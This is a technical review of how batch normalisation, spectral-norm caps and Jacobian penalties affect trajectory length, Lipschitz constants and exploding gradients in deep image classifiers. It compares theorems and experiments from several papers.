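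These experiments are weaker evidence against the cap itself, because the cap still allowed a lot of stretching. The cap chosen for the CIFAR-10 network limited the spectral norm of each layer to 4. With 19 layers of weights, the network's Lipschitz constant could be as high as 4¹⁹, or about 270 billion. To guarantee low sensitivity, the cap would have to be close to 1 at every layer.

### Networks that fail when the cap is strict

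Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, tried such a strict limit on residual networks. They fixed the spectral norm of every convolutional and fully connected layer at 1. To give each normalisation layer a Lipschitz constant of 1 as well, they divided its output by its largest stretch factor. Because these layers had no learned scale, that factor was 1 divided by the smallest running standard deviation.

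Networks with these layers either diverged or failed to train, and Srinivas and colleagues concluded that training needs the scale that batch normalisation introduces. This is plausible. If the smallest standard deviation is 0.1, the layer's largest stretch factor is 10. Dividing the layer's output by 10 leaves every channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, and a weight layer with spectral norm 1 can't restore the lost size because it can't lengthen any signal. In such a network the normalisation layer helps by enlarging signals, the opposite of the role Raghu and colleagues give it.

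To solve this, they let each normalisation layer stretch its input by up to a learned limit and added a penalty on the logarithm of that limit. The networks then trained normally. With a further penalty on the curvature of the nonlinear functions, the networks reached 77.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.4% for a standard network.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram found that normalisation layers can counteract a cap on the layers before them. In *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (2024), they clipped a convolution to smaller and smaller spectral norms, and the normalisation layer after it stretched more, so the combined stretch of the two layers fell only slightly. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) reports that the combined norm also fell in every layer of a ResNet-18 (a residual network with 18 layers)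 trained with a spectral penalty, so the compensation is only partial. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeats the finding that normalisation layers compensate for clipping. Nobody seems to have published a new test of a length penalty against batch normalisation in 2025 or 2026.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also removed all the normalisation layers. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with accuracy in per cent. Adversarial images are test images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes. The attack in this experiment is a standard method called projected gradient descent.

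| | Test images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, no clipping | 94.8 | 22.2 |
| Batch normalisation, convolutions clipped to 1 | 95.3 | 24.5 |
| No batch normalisation, convolutions clipped to 1 | 92.1 | 41.4 |

Without batch normalisation, the clipped network was much more robust but about three points less accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that batch normalisation improves accuracy by making a network less sensitive. However, the table doesn't show how much accuracy clipping adds on its own, because it includes no unclipped network without batch normalisation.

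Clipping the normalisation layers to 1 as well interfered with training and gave 90.6% accuracy. Clipping the combined effect of each convolution and its normalisation layer instead kept accuracy at 94.6% and gave 25.0% accuracy on adversarial images. Deep Layer Aggregation, a more complex architecture, did not train without batch normalisation at the default settings, with or without clipping.

### Penalising the input-output Jacobian

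Caps on separate layers only loosely limit the network's worst-case stretching. A penalty on derivatives at the training images comes closer to limiting the average local stretching that determines trajectory length. Srinivas and colleagues included such a penalty in their comparisons, applied to the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gradient is the transposed input-output Jacobian multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so the penalty limits only the stretching that affects the loss.

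In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered the average gradient norm on test images, a measure of average sensitivity, from 19.7 to 8.9. Accuracy on ordinary test images did not improve, going from 77.4% to 77.2%, a difference within the variation between runs. Under a small adversarial disturbance, however, accuracy rose from 37.6% to 61.1%. Batch normalisation, which the standard ResNet-18 includes, may already have provided whatever benefit lower sensitivity can give. Applying the penalty to networks without batch normalisation, after matching their starting scale as Dauphin and Cubuk did, would test this possibility.

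Reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, provides a looser comparison. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared three methods on small versions of Atari games: dividing weight matrices by their spectral norm, penalising gradients and adding batch normalisation. Spectral normalisation outperformed the other two, even after extensive tuning of the gradient penalty. In a small network with every layer normalised, performance recovered only when the researchers allowed the layers to stretch their inputs by more than a factor of 1, much as in Srinivas and colleagues' image classifiers.

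## Theory of random networks and the growth of length with depth

Raghu and colleagues also published a theorem stating that the expected length of a trajectory grows exponentially with depth in networks with random weights. The theorem is wrong for the starting weights that most people use because it is missing a factor of 2. Later work found that a random ReLU network without batch normalisation keeps a trajectory at roughly its original length. Adding batch normalisation to every layer makes the trajectory grow.

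### The published theorem

The theorem covers fully connected networks in which every hidden layer has k units and the weights are independent, normally distributed random numbers with variance σ_w²/k. For ReLU networks, it puts the expected length after d layers at no less than the order of

(σ_w · √(k/(k + 1)))^d · (length of the input path)

At He initialisation (σ_w² = 2) with k = 100, the factor for each layer is 1.41, so fifty layers would lengthen a path about 26 million times.

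The proof takes two neighbouring points on the path and follows them through the network one layer at a time. Let z be the signals at one point and z + δ the signals at its neighbour. The next layer multiplies both by a random matrix W, adds the same biases, and applies the ReLU, which sets about half of the units to zero. The biases cancel in the difference between the points, so only W matters.

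W determines both how the gap δ changes and which units the ReLU switches off. Raghu and colleagues therefore split W into a part that acts on the direction of z and a part that acts on the directions perpendicular to it. These parts are independent if the weights are normally distributed. The part acting on z determines which units are active, so knowing which units are active doesn't change the distribution of the other part.

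They then track only δ⊥, the component of the gap perpendicular to z. In each active unit, the matrix turns it into a random number with standard deviation σ_w‖δ⊥‖/√k. About k/2 units are active, so the length of the new gap is roughly

(σ_w/√k) · √(k/2) · ‖δ⊥‖ = (σ_w/√2) · ‖δ⊥‖

Applying this repeatedly gives the growth over many layers, and adding up the gaps along the path gives the path's length. The argument covers an arc between two images, but not paths that run straight towards or away from the origin, because their gaps have no perpendicular component.

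### The missing factor of 2

At He initialisation, σ_w/√2 equals 1, so this rough calculation predicts no growth. The full proof uses cruder inequalities and gets a smaller factor, (σ_w/2) · √(k/(k + 1)), which still gives a valid lower bound. In the last step, however, Raghu and colleagues drop the ½. Dropping a constant is usually acceptable when only the order of magnitude matters, but this one appears once per layer, and over 50 layers it amounts to a factor of about 10¹⁵.

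Hanin and colleagues pointed out the error in 2021 and confirmed it with the original researchers. By then, Price and Tanner had repeated the error in a theorem about sparse networks. With the ½ restored, the bound for 50 layers of width 100 is about 0.00000002 times the input length, which is correct but almost uninformative. The corrected bound implies growth only when σ_w² is above 4, twice the He value, so it is no longer surprising that Raghu and colleagues found no exponential growth at step 0 in their own CIFAR-10 network.

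Their result for hard-tanh networks drops a constant in a similar way, but their simulations of these networks do show exponential growth when the random weights are large.

### Length at He initialisation

Hanin and colleagues went beyond correcting the bound and calculated the expected length distortion itself. For a fully connected ReLU network at He initialisation it is

C · √(n_out/n_in) · exp(−(5/8) · Σ 1/n_ℓ)

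Here n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs, n_ℓ is the width of hidden layer ℓ, and the sum runs over the hidden layers. C depends only on the number of outputs and is slightly below 1 (0.95 for five outputs).

A network with 50 layers of weights has 49 hidden layers. If each has width 100, the sum is 0.49 and the exponential is 0.74. When the input and output have the same dimension, a path keeps about three quarters of its length, or about a fifth if the hidden layers have width 20 instead.

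The square root reflects a change of scale between input and output. A network with 768 inputs and 5 outputs shortens paths to about 0.08 of their length, but it also shrinks the signals by the same factor on average.

Length stays under control because the layers' random weights are independent. The input-output Jacobian is a product of one Jacobian per layer:

J = J_L · … · J₂ · J₁

The first layer multiplies the length of a short step by a random factor and turns the step in a random direction. The next layer's weights are independent of that direction, so they stretch the step by a typical amount rather than the maximum possible. The total stretch is therefore a product of independent factors. At He initialisation, with layers of equal width n, the square of each factor averages 1 because about n/2 units are active and each contributes 2/n on average.

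The slight shrinkage comes from random variation around that average. The numbers 0.5 and 1.5 average 1, but their square roots average 0.97. In the same way, a layer's factor averages a little less than 1 although its square averages exactly 1. The squared factor has variance 5/n, which lowers the average of its square root by about an eighth of that variance, giving the 5/(8n) in the formula. For n = 100 the average factor is 0.994, and 49 such factors multiply to 0.74.

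Hanin and colleagues checked the formula on 500 random networks for each architecture, and the average lengths closely matched it. They also proved that the standard deviation of the distortion never exceeds √(n_out/n_in), so very long paths are rare. In smaller tests, convolutional and residual networks showed a similar modest shrinkage with depth.

These results concern typical paths. For the worst case, *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Zhou and Schoellig, 2019) derives an upper bound that grows by a factor of 2.8 per layer at He initialisation.

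### What larger weights do

If all the weights and biases in the 50-layer network are 10% larger, each layer's Jacobian is 1.1 times as large, so the expected length is about 117 (1.1⁵⁰) times as large. A path of length 1 then ends with a length of about 86 instead of 0.74, although the scaled weight variance σ_w² has risen only from 2 to 2.42. In a seven-layer network, the same change would roughly double the length.

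He initialisation is therefore close to the boundary between shrinking and growing paths, and slightly larger weights in every layer are enough to cross it. Hanin and colleagues object that earlier researchers found exponential growth by considering unrealistically large weights. That is a fair criticism of a theory about the start of training, but weights can grow during training, as they did in every layer of the CIFAR-10 network that Raghu and colleagues measured. The correction removes exponential growth at the start, but training could still cause it later.

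We can't use the formula to predict how much growth to expect in a trained network, because training makes the weights of different layers depend on one another, so the directions they stretch most may line up. Hanin and colleagues note that their results may not hold after training. They suggest, as an intuition, that training tends to find solutions near the starting weights, where the network is still well behaved.

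This growth is mostly magnification. The signals become larger along with the path, so the path is no more folded relative to its size. Batch normalisation is scale-invariant, so it cancels this growth, and to that extent the theory supports Raghu and colleagues' explanation.

### Exploding gradients with batch normalisation

Batch normalisation also has its own effect on random networks. In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) studied it in fully connected networks without skip connections. A mean-field theory treats layers as infinitely wide, so averages over their units become exact.

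Yang and colleagues tracked how similar the examples in a batch are to one another at each layer. With common nonlinear functions, the batch settles after some layers into a state where all examples have signals of the same size and every pair is separated by the same angle. Beyond that depth, the gradient of the loss grows by a constant factor at each layer as it travels back towards the input, and the gradients with respect to the weights grow at the same rate.

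Their rates are for the squared size of the gradient. With ReLUs, the rate falls towards π/(π − 1), or about 1.467 per layer, as the batch size grows. In a linear network, which has normalisation layers but no nonlinear functions such as ReLUs between them, the rate is (B − 2)/(B − 3), where B is the batch size. The size of the gradient grows by the square root of these rates. The table applies their formulas to 50 layers.

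| Batch size | Growth with ReLUs | Growth in a linear network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 2 million times | 95 times |
| 64 | about 22,000 times | 1.5 times |
| Very large | about 14,000 times | none |

Yang and colleagues prove that, in the symmetrical arrangement, gradients grow whatever the activation function, and most slowly in a linear network. Smaller starting weights don't help, because the normalisation layers cancel their scale. Ioffe and Szegedy had conjectured that batch normalisation might bring the singular values of each layer's Jacobian, its stretch factors along its principal directions, close to 1, but at initialisation it moves them away from 1. Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017) had reported that batch normalisation does not in general prevent exploding gradients in fully connected networks.

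The effect limits depth in practice. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, ReLU networks with more than about 50 layers did not train at any batch size. Residual networks behave differently at initialisation because their skip connections carry signals around the normalised layers.

### From gradients to path lengths

Luther and Seung (2019), in *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks*, give a simple explanation of the ReLU rate and of what happens to paths. At He initialisation, a layer preserves the average squared size of the signals but brings different inputs closer together, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so acquire a component that all inputs share. For unrelated inputs, one layer reduces the standard deviation of each channel to about 0.83 of its previous value.

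Without normalisation, this contraction slows as the inputs become more alike, but batch normalisation keeps restarting it. Each normalisation layer subtracts the shared component and divides by the reduced standard deviation. This multiplies the remaining differences by 1/0.83, or about 1.21, so the next layer again receives dissimilar inputs. Squaring this factor gives the 1.467 that Yang and colleagues derived. In simulated networks with 50 layers of 3,000 units, Luther and Seung measured a change of 0.381 per layer in the logarithm of the squared gradient, against a predicted 0.383.

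The 1.21 is the stretch factor γ/σ with γ = 1, so it applies to paths as well as gradients. In the limit of wide layers and large batches, the hidden layers of a 50-layer network with batch normalisation stretch paths to about 14,000 times their original length at the start of training, while those of a network without it leave the length about the same. Batch normalisation therefore initially does the opposite of what Raghu and colleagues' explanation requires.

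Their measurements at step 0, when the normalisation layers divided by variances close to zero, agree with this in direction, but a factor of 1.21 is far too small to explain them fully.

Once training begins, the comparison depends on how much the weights grow. A network without batch normalisation would match a growth of 1.21 per layer if training raised its weight variance from 2 to about 2.9 in every layer and the weights otherwise stayed random. An increase of that size is possible, given the weight growth that Raghu and colleagues plotted for their CIFAR-10 network. A trained network without batch normalisation could therefore stretch paths more than a normalised network does at the start of training. But training also changes the normalised network, and we can't predict from these theories whether it will then stretch paths more or less.

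Larger weights magnify a path, whereas batch normalisation makes it fold more and more with depth. This is because batch normalisation keeps unrelated inputs at a fixed typical distance while the path between them becomes 1.21 times as long at each layer. The ratio of the path's length to the distance between its ends, which doesn't depend on scale, therefore grows exponentially with depth. Without normalisation, this ratio rises much more slowly, because the ends slowly draw together while the path's length barely changes.

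### Where gradients and lengths differ

Gradients and path lengths both depend on the Jacobian J. A short step u in the input becomes Ju at the output, while a gradient g at the output becomes Jᵀg at the input, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. Averaged over all directions, the squared lengths of Ju and Jᵀg depend only on the sum of the squared entries of J. In a random network no direction is special, so gradients and path lengths grow at the same rate with depth.

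This link weakens during training. When a classifier fits an example confidently, g is close to zero, and so is the gradient at the input. The path through that example can still be long, because its length doesn't involve the loss.

In *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, Hanin explains that gradients with respect to the weights also depend on the size of the signals entering each layer. Rescaling the hidden layers can therefore change these gradients without changing the network's function. Hanin also proves that, at He initialisation, the average squared entries of J don't depend on depth, but their variation grows exponentially with Σ 1/n_ℓ. A deep, narrow network can thus have very uneven gradients even though its expected length distortion shrinks.

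Another difference is that Yang and colleagues' gradients include each example's effect on the mean and variance of its batch, whereas length distortion is usually defined with these statistics fixed. They illustrate this with a linear network and two batches of 64 points arranged in a circle. The batches are identical except for one point. At every layer each circle becomes an ellipse, so the network doesn't fold it. Yet the two batches become less alike with depth, because the differing point changes the statistics that the network applies to all the others. With fixed statistics, the same network would be a single linear map plus a constant shift.

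### After one training step

Yang and colleagues also measured weights and gradients in ReLU networks over the first ten steps of training. Initially, the weights were the same size in every layer and the gradients grew exponentially towards the input, so the first update was largest in the early layers and greatly enlarged their weights. Because of scale invariance, larger weights before a normalisation layer have proportionally smaller gradients. The very wide range of gradient sizes shrank sharply after a single step and then stayed fairly stable.

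This helps explain how networks with 10 to 50 layers can train despite their exploding gradients. In deeper networks, the gradients in the early layers became so small after the first step that those layers hardly changed.

The smaller range of gradients doesn't show that the network stretches its inputs less. If the first update multiplied a layer's weights by 100 without changing their direction, the gradients with respect to those weights would fall by a factor of 100, but every output path would keep its length. Real updates also change the weights' direction, so the stretching may well change, but one would have to measure it separately.

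### Avoiding the explosion

Yang and colleagues call the explosion unavoidable, but their proof assumes normally distributed weights. *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (Meterez, Immer and colleagues, 2023) constructs a batch-normalised network that avoids the explosion. Its weights start as random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect signals without changing their length. The network is linear apart from its normalisation layers, the batch size equals the width, and for mathematical convenience the normalisation layers don't subtract the mean.

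In this network, only the normalisation layers can stretch their inputs. With depth, they push the examples in a batch towards right angles to one another, and the closer the examples get, the less a normalisation layer changes them. The extra stretching shrinks exponentially from layer to layer, so its total stays bounded however many layers there are.

The resulting theorem bounds the expected logarithm of the gradient's size at any depth. The bound is very loose because it grows with the fifth power of the width, which is 10 billion for a width of 100. It rules out unlimited growth with depth but doesn't guarantee that gradients are small. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with networks of that width, the gradients stayed roughly constant as Meterez and colleagues added layers. With normally distributed weights, the gradients grew exponentially.

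The theorem also requires that no example in the batch is a weighted sum of the others. Most batches from common image datasets meet this condition, but a batch containing the same image twice doesn't, and in that case the gradients exploded. The layers can't separate two identical images, but if the images differ slightly, the normalisation layers eventually push their representations towards right angles to each other, which turns a tiny difference into a large one. Soleymani and colleagues connect the worst-case growth in their own theorem to this effect.

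Nonlinear functions bring the explosion back, because they keep disturbing the arrangement that the normalisation layers produce. For tanh (a smooth S-shaped function) and sine, Meterez and colleagues counter this by shrinking the function's input more strongly in deeper layers, which makes the function almost linear there. With this change and ordinary batch normalisation, training accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended little on depth. The networks also did much better than a linear one, so their nonlinear functions were still contributing.

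Yang and colleagues found that a larger ε can also prevent the explosion. This constant, usually about 0.00001, limits the stretch factor γ/√(σ² + ε) to γ/√ε. With γ = 1 and ε = 1, a normalisation layer can't lengthen any path while its statistics are fixed. In their experiments, gradients stopped exploding when ε was near 1, and very deep networks became trainable. In a 19-layer VGG network on CIFAR-100, the benefit they reported from larger values of ε was faster training, especially early on.

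## Two opposed theorems on worst-case sensitivity

In November 2025, Than argued that normalisation layers reduce a network's Lipschitz constant exponentially as their number grows, and that this is why normalised networks generalise well. A year later, Soleymani and colleagues proved that networks with batch normalisation can have Lipschitz constants that grow exponentially with depth. The two results are compatible because they describe different functions. We can infer little from either about the length of an ordinary path between two images.

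### Than's upper bound

Than uses the rule that the Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. A weight matrix W_k can't lengthen any step by more than its spectral norm ‖W_k‖, and a ReLU can't lengthen a step at all. For a chain of K layers, each with batch normalisation, this gives

L ≤ ∏ ‖W_k‖ · ∏ ‖1/σ_k‖

where 1/σ_k is the list of values 1/√(σ² + ε) for the channels of layer k. The statistics are fixed, as they are after training. If every layer's σ is large, the second product shrinks exponentially as layers are added.

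For comparison, Than constructs an unnormalised network whose worst-case sensitivity equals the product of its weight norms. Each weight matrix multiplies the signals by a constant. With ten layers and a constant of 3, positive inputs come out 59,049 times as large. Normalisation layers would cancel this growth, as they cancel any growth that comes purely from larger weights.

Next, Than proves that test loss is bounded by the training loss, plus a sampling error, plus a term that depends on the network's local sensitivity. To calculate that last term, one divides the input space into regions, multiplies the Lipschitz constant of the loss in each region by the typical distance between points there, and averages the results. A network that changes slowly around its training images is therefore guaranteed to perform similarly on nearby images.

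To see whether σ is large in practice, Than trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. At He initialisation, the variances of the inputs to the normalisation layers were small. In several layers they then rose far above 1, and in some they kept rising after the training error was close to zero. The product of the weight norms reached about 10⁵⁰. The product of the 1/σ factors across the network's 20 normalisation layers was about 10⁻²⁵, which corresponds to a σ of about 18 per layer.

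### What the measured reduction leaves

Multiplying the two figures gives 10²⁵, so the bound still allows the network to stretch some path by that factor. Although Than scaled the images so that no two were more than 2 apart, a constant this large makes the guarantee on test loss uninformative unless typical distances within a region are around 10⁻²⁵. The local constants in the original theorem could be far smaller than the global one, but Than doesn't measure them.

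The reduction factor also depends on the scale of the weights before each normalisation layer, which has no effect on the function because of scale invariance. Making each of these 20 weight matrices ten times as large would raise the weight product to 10⁷⁰ and lower the reduction factor to 10⁻⁴⁵, but the network would compute the same outputs and the bound would still be 10²⁵. The reduction factor of 10⁻²⁵ therefore doesn't measure how much smoother batch normalisation made this network. Training without normalisation would also have produced different weights, so the weight product of 10⁵⁰ doesn't measure how sensitive the network would have been without it.

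The cancellation is only partial for other changes to the weights. The spectral norm depends on the direction that a matrix stretches most, whereas σ depends on how the matrix acts on the signals it receives, so training can change one more than the other.

The lemma that supplies the normalisation factors also contains a mistake. The correct factor for each layer is the largest absolute entry of its diagonal Jacobian, which is the largest |γ|/σ, as in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*. Than instead uses the Euclidean norm of all the entries. A layer with 512 channels, σ = 2 and γ = 1 halves every distance, but the lemma gives it a Lipschitz constant of 11.3.

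The upper bound still holds, because the Euclidean length of a list is never smaller than its largest entry. But the mistake makes the bound much weaker, so correcting it helps Than's case. A standard ResNet-18 has five normalisation layers at each of the widths 64, 128, 256 and 512. If all channels in a layer had the same σ, the lemma would give a reduction factor of only about 0.004, when the true factor is 10⁻²⁵.

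Another problem is that the ResNet-18 figure appears to use a single σ for each layer, whereas the channel with the smallest σ determines the layer's Lipschitz constant. If one channel has a σ of 0.5 and all the others have a σ of 20, the constant is 2 rather than 0.05.

Than also leaves out γ and acknowledges this as a limitation. The limitation is serious for a theory of capacity (the range of functions a network can represent) because γ and β let training undo the normalisation.

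The formula also applies only to plain chains of layers, while a ResNet-18 consists mainly of blocks with skip connections. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) handle such a block by adding 1 to the constant of its normalised branch, so the bound for the block can't fall below 1, however small the branch's constant becomes.

Finally, the argument depends on large variances, which are missing at the start of training. In a wide, fully connected ReLU network at He initialisation, batch normalisation ends up dividing by a σ of about 0.83, which lengthens paths. By a rough calculation, adding it to 20 hidden layers raises the product bound from about 1 billion to 50 billion, and the stretching of a typical path from about 1 to about 46. Both changes are the opposite of what Than's explanation requires, and the bound is about a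 billion times the typical value with or without batch normalisation.

Products of layer norms are also poor at predicting which networks generalise. *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (2021) compares two estimates of the Lipschitz constant used in a measure of generalisation, the product of the weights' spectral norms and the largest Jacobian norm on the training set. In one version of the measure, the Jacobian norm gave the better score on seven of eight groups of networks. For fully connected networks with batch normalisation, using it raised the score from 0.31 to 37.0.

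### How a tiny difference between batches can grow

Soleymani and colleagues write a batch as a matrix with one row per example and one column per channel. Their basic network, like that of Meterez and colleagues, has orthogonal weights and is linear apart from its normalisation layers, so only these layers can stretch their inputs. Each normalisation layer divides every channel by that channel's norm over the batch, without subtracting the mean.

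A batch of two images with two channels is enough to show how this happens. In batch Y, both images have the signals (1, 1). In batch X, one image has (1.001, 0.999) and the other has (0.999, 1.001). Suppose the orthogonal matrix replaces the two channels with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The table tracks the difference channel.

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Batch Y, before and after normalisation | 0 | 0 |
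| Batch X, before normalisation | 0.0014 | −0.0014 |
| Batch X, after normalisation | 0.71 | −0.71 |

A tiny ε keeps the layer from dividing zero by zero in batch Y. The sum channel is the same in both batches. The batches began 0.002 apart and are now 1 apart, so this one layer has stretched the distance between them by a factor of 500. A smaller initial difference gives a larger stretch, and the stretch can grow without limit as ε goes to zero.

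Batch Y is rank-deficient, meaning at least one example is a weighted sum of the others (here, a copy). Later layers can't change this, because neither multiplying by a matrix nor rescaling the channels can increase the batch's rank. Batch X is nearly rank-deficient but still has full rank, so normalisation can still push its examples apart.

The theorem extends this to networks of any depth m. For suitable orthogonal weights, the Lipschitz constant is at least

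C · e^(am)

where C and a are positive constants that don't depend on depth. The proof tracks a quantity called isotropy, which is 0 for a rank-deficient batch and 1 when all the examples have the same size and are at right angles. It is the geometric mean of the eigenvalues of XᵀX divided by their ordinary mean.

Meterez and colleagues showed that a random orthogonal matrix followed by normalisation increases isotropy on average. Some orthogonal matrix must increase it by at least the average amount, so Soleymani and colleagues choose such a matrix at every layer. Isotropy then grows by at least a fixed factor per layer until it is close to 1.

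The proof starts with a full-rank batch so close to a rank-deficient one that m layers are just enough to bring the full-rank batch's isotropy near 1. The two batches are exponentially close at the input but at least a fixed distance apart at the output. Dividing the output distance by the input distance gives the lower bound.

This doesn't contradict the gradient bound that Meterez and colleagues proved for a similar network. Their bound holds for a given batch and weakens as the batch approaches rank deficiency, and Soleymani and colleagues move the batch closer to it with each layer they add.

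The guaranteed growth is slow. With two channels, the proof's constants give less than 7% per layer, so the guaranteed stretch is below 3 for 20 layers and about 18 for 50. The true worst case can be much larger, as the two-image example shows. Meterez and colleagues note that a single layer with a suitable orthogonal matrix can bring a full-rank batch to perfect isotropy.

Soleymani and colleagues extend the result to wider networks and to layers that subtract the mean. They also add ReLUs, with every β set to 2 so that all signals are positive and the ReLUs leave them unchanged. An exponentially small disturbance to the input can then change the decision of a linear classifier placed on the output.

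The same construction gives a theorem about sensitivity to the weights. If the two batches are used instead as two versions of the first layer's weight matrix, an exponentially small change in the weights produces a large change in the output. Than had concluded that normalisation makes the training loss exponentially smoother as a function of the weights, but that conclusion assumes σ stays fixed as the weights change, and in training σ changes with them.

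### Random pairs and noisy images

Rotating a pair of bad batches gives another bad pair for the same network, so there are infinitely many such pairs. They can still be extremely rare, just as a line contains infinitely many points but has no area.

Soleymani and colleagues checked this in networks with two channels, choosing each layer's rotation to increase isotropy as much as possible. The distance between the constructed pairs grew exponentially with depth, as predicted. For random nearby pairs, which differed by Gaussian noise, the median stretch and even the 95th percentile barely changed with depth.

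They then looked for signs of the mechanism in a ready-trained ResNet-56 with batch normalisation, using CIFAR-10 images. A grid of pixels is a matrix, and one can write it as a sum of simple patterns whose strengths are its singular values. Most of the variation in a CIFAR-10 image comes from a few of these patterns. Soleymani and colleagues compared four kinds of noise of equal strength:

- independent noise in every pixel
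- a random offset for each row
- a random offset for each column
- noise in the singular values, which makes existing patterns stronger or weaker without adding new ones

Singular-value noise did much less damage than the other three to the network's accuracy, confidence and margin (the lead of the correct class over the other classes). The researchers conclude that batch normalisation amplifies disturbances that add new patterns to an image.

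The experiment is weak evidence for that mechanism. In the theorem, rank describes how the examples in a batch relate to one another, but in the experiment it describes the pixels of a single image, and the theorem doesn't connect the two. Row and column offsets also fit the explanation poorly. Each adds at most one new pattern, and in the researchers' measurements they often left the image's effective rank unchanged or lowered it, yet they were much more harmful than singular-value noise.

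There was no ResNet-56 without batch normalisation for comparison, so we can't tell whether an unnormalised network would respond differently. Soleymani and colleagues trained small matched networks with and without batch normalisation on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. The networks with it often stayed accurate under slight noise but lost accuracy more sharply as the noise increased, while those without it tended to decline gradually. This suggests batch normalisation affects robustness to noise, but it doesn't show that rank is the cause.

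### Why both theorems can hold

Than gives an upper bound for a network that divides by fixed values of σ. Soleymani and colleagues give a lower bound for a network that recalculates σ from each batch, and show only that some weights and pairs of batches reach it. The upper bound can be small and the lower bound large without contradiction, because they apply to different functions.

Both theorems also imply that a normalisation layer is dangerous when a channel has a small σ. In the two-image example, the stretch of 500 arises because the difference channel of batch X has a norm of only 0.002. If we stored that norm and used it as a fixed statistic, the layer would multiply the channel by 500 for every input, and the same factor would appear in Than's product. His bound is small only when no channel has a small σ, and the other theorem relies on batches in which at least one channel has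 a small σ.

In practice, ε limits how far a small σ can stretch a batch. *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks* (2020) derives a Lipschitz constant of 2/√ε for a normalisation layer that recalculates its statistics. With ε at 0.00001, this is about 632. The limit applies to each layer separately, so the constant for 20 layers could in principle reach 10⁵⁶. Soleymani and colleagues state that their conclusion still holds with ε included.

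Which theorem applies depends on whether the network is still being trained. During training, the lower bound is relevant to how the loss responds to changes in weights and inputs. After training, batch normalisation uses running statistics, so the linear network in the lower-bound proof would become a single linear map and would no longer separate full-rank from rank-deficient batches. The lower bound therefore doesn't directly concern the function whose test accuracy we want to explain.

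Some methods also use the fixed-σ bound during training. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), a method for guaranteeing that small disturbances can't change a network's answer, penalises this bound even though σ still varies with the batch. In its experiments, this regularised the Lipschitz constant effectively.

### What the theorems imply for paths between images

For Than's ResNet-18, the upper bound implies that a path of length 1 between two images can't be longer than about 10²⁵ at the output. Almost any real length would satisfy this limit, and it doesn't show that the path would be longer without batch normalisation.

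The lower bound is no more informative about ordinary paths. Suppose one image in a training batch gradually changes into another while the rest of the batch stays the same. If the batch comes close to rank deficiency on the way, the outputs may change abruptly. But a stretch factor of 500 over a segment of length 0.002 adds only 1 to the length of the path. In Soleymani and colleagues' network, the output batch has a fixed overall size, so two outputs are at most twice that size apart. A path becomes very long only if it turns back on itself many times, and a theorem about one pair of batches doesn't show that it will.

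Measurements by Khromov and Singh are more relevant to the question. They computed the product bound for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with fixed normalisation statistics, and found that it was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the largest Jacobian norm across a sample of 200,000 images.

A network might be most sensitive at points between its training images. To check, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 training images with the largest Jacobian norms in a ResNet-18 and measured the norm at a million blends of them. The blends had larger norms than the training images as a whole, but by less than a factor of two. Every point on a straight line between two images is a blend of this kind, and a path's length distortion can't exceed the average Jacobian norm along it. So along paths between images, this network doesn't seem to reach the extreme sensitivity that the product bound allows.

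## Surveys of trained networks on sensitivity and generalisation

If short trajectories explain why networks with batch normalisation generalise better, then networks that respond weakly to small changes in their inputs should generally make fewer mistakes on new data. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) tested this on thousands of trained networks in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. Their co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had also worked on the original trajectory-length proposal. They found that low sensitivity and good generalisation go together, but the measure that tracked generalisation best differs from trajectory length in an important way.

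### The two measures

Novak and colleagues compared fully connected image classifiers by generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. In most experiments they kept only networks with 100% training accuracy, so any difference in the gap came from test accuracy.

Their main measure uses the input-output Jacobian J, with the class probabilities as the outputs. They took its Frobenius norm,

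‖J‖ = √(Σ Jᵢⱼ²)

and averaged it over test images. If one adds independent noise of small variance ε to every input value, the squared change in the probabilities averages about ε‖J‖². The Jacobian norm is therefore a measure of average sensitivity, over all directions around real images.

Novak and colleagues also counted transitions, the points along a path through input space where some unit switches on or off. They used a closed path through horizontally shifted copies of a test image. A ReLU network is linear within any region where the same units stay active, so it can bend a straight path only at a transition. The Jacobian norm instead measures how strongly the network stretches small steps.

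### What the 2018 survey found

In the largest experiment, Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with widths from 1 to 65,536 units, depths from 2 to 65 layers, and various activation functions and optimisers. Of these, 2,160 reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. Networks with a lower Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller generalisation gap on both datasets and, in a smaller experiment, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Training loss predicted the gap poorly. The number of transitions also predicted it poorly when networks differed in size, because larger networks have more units that can switch.

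Some networks in the large experiment started with weights eight times the usual size, so the range of sensitivities was probably much wider than in practice. But the smaller experiment used standard starting weights and showed the same relationship, so extreme networks can't fully explain it.

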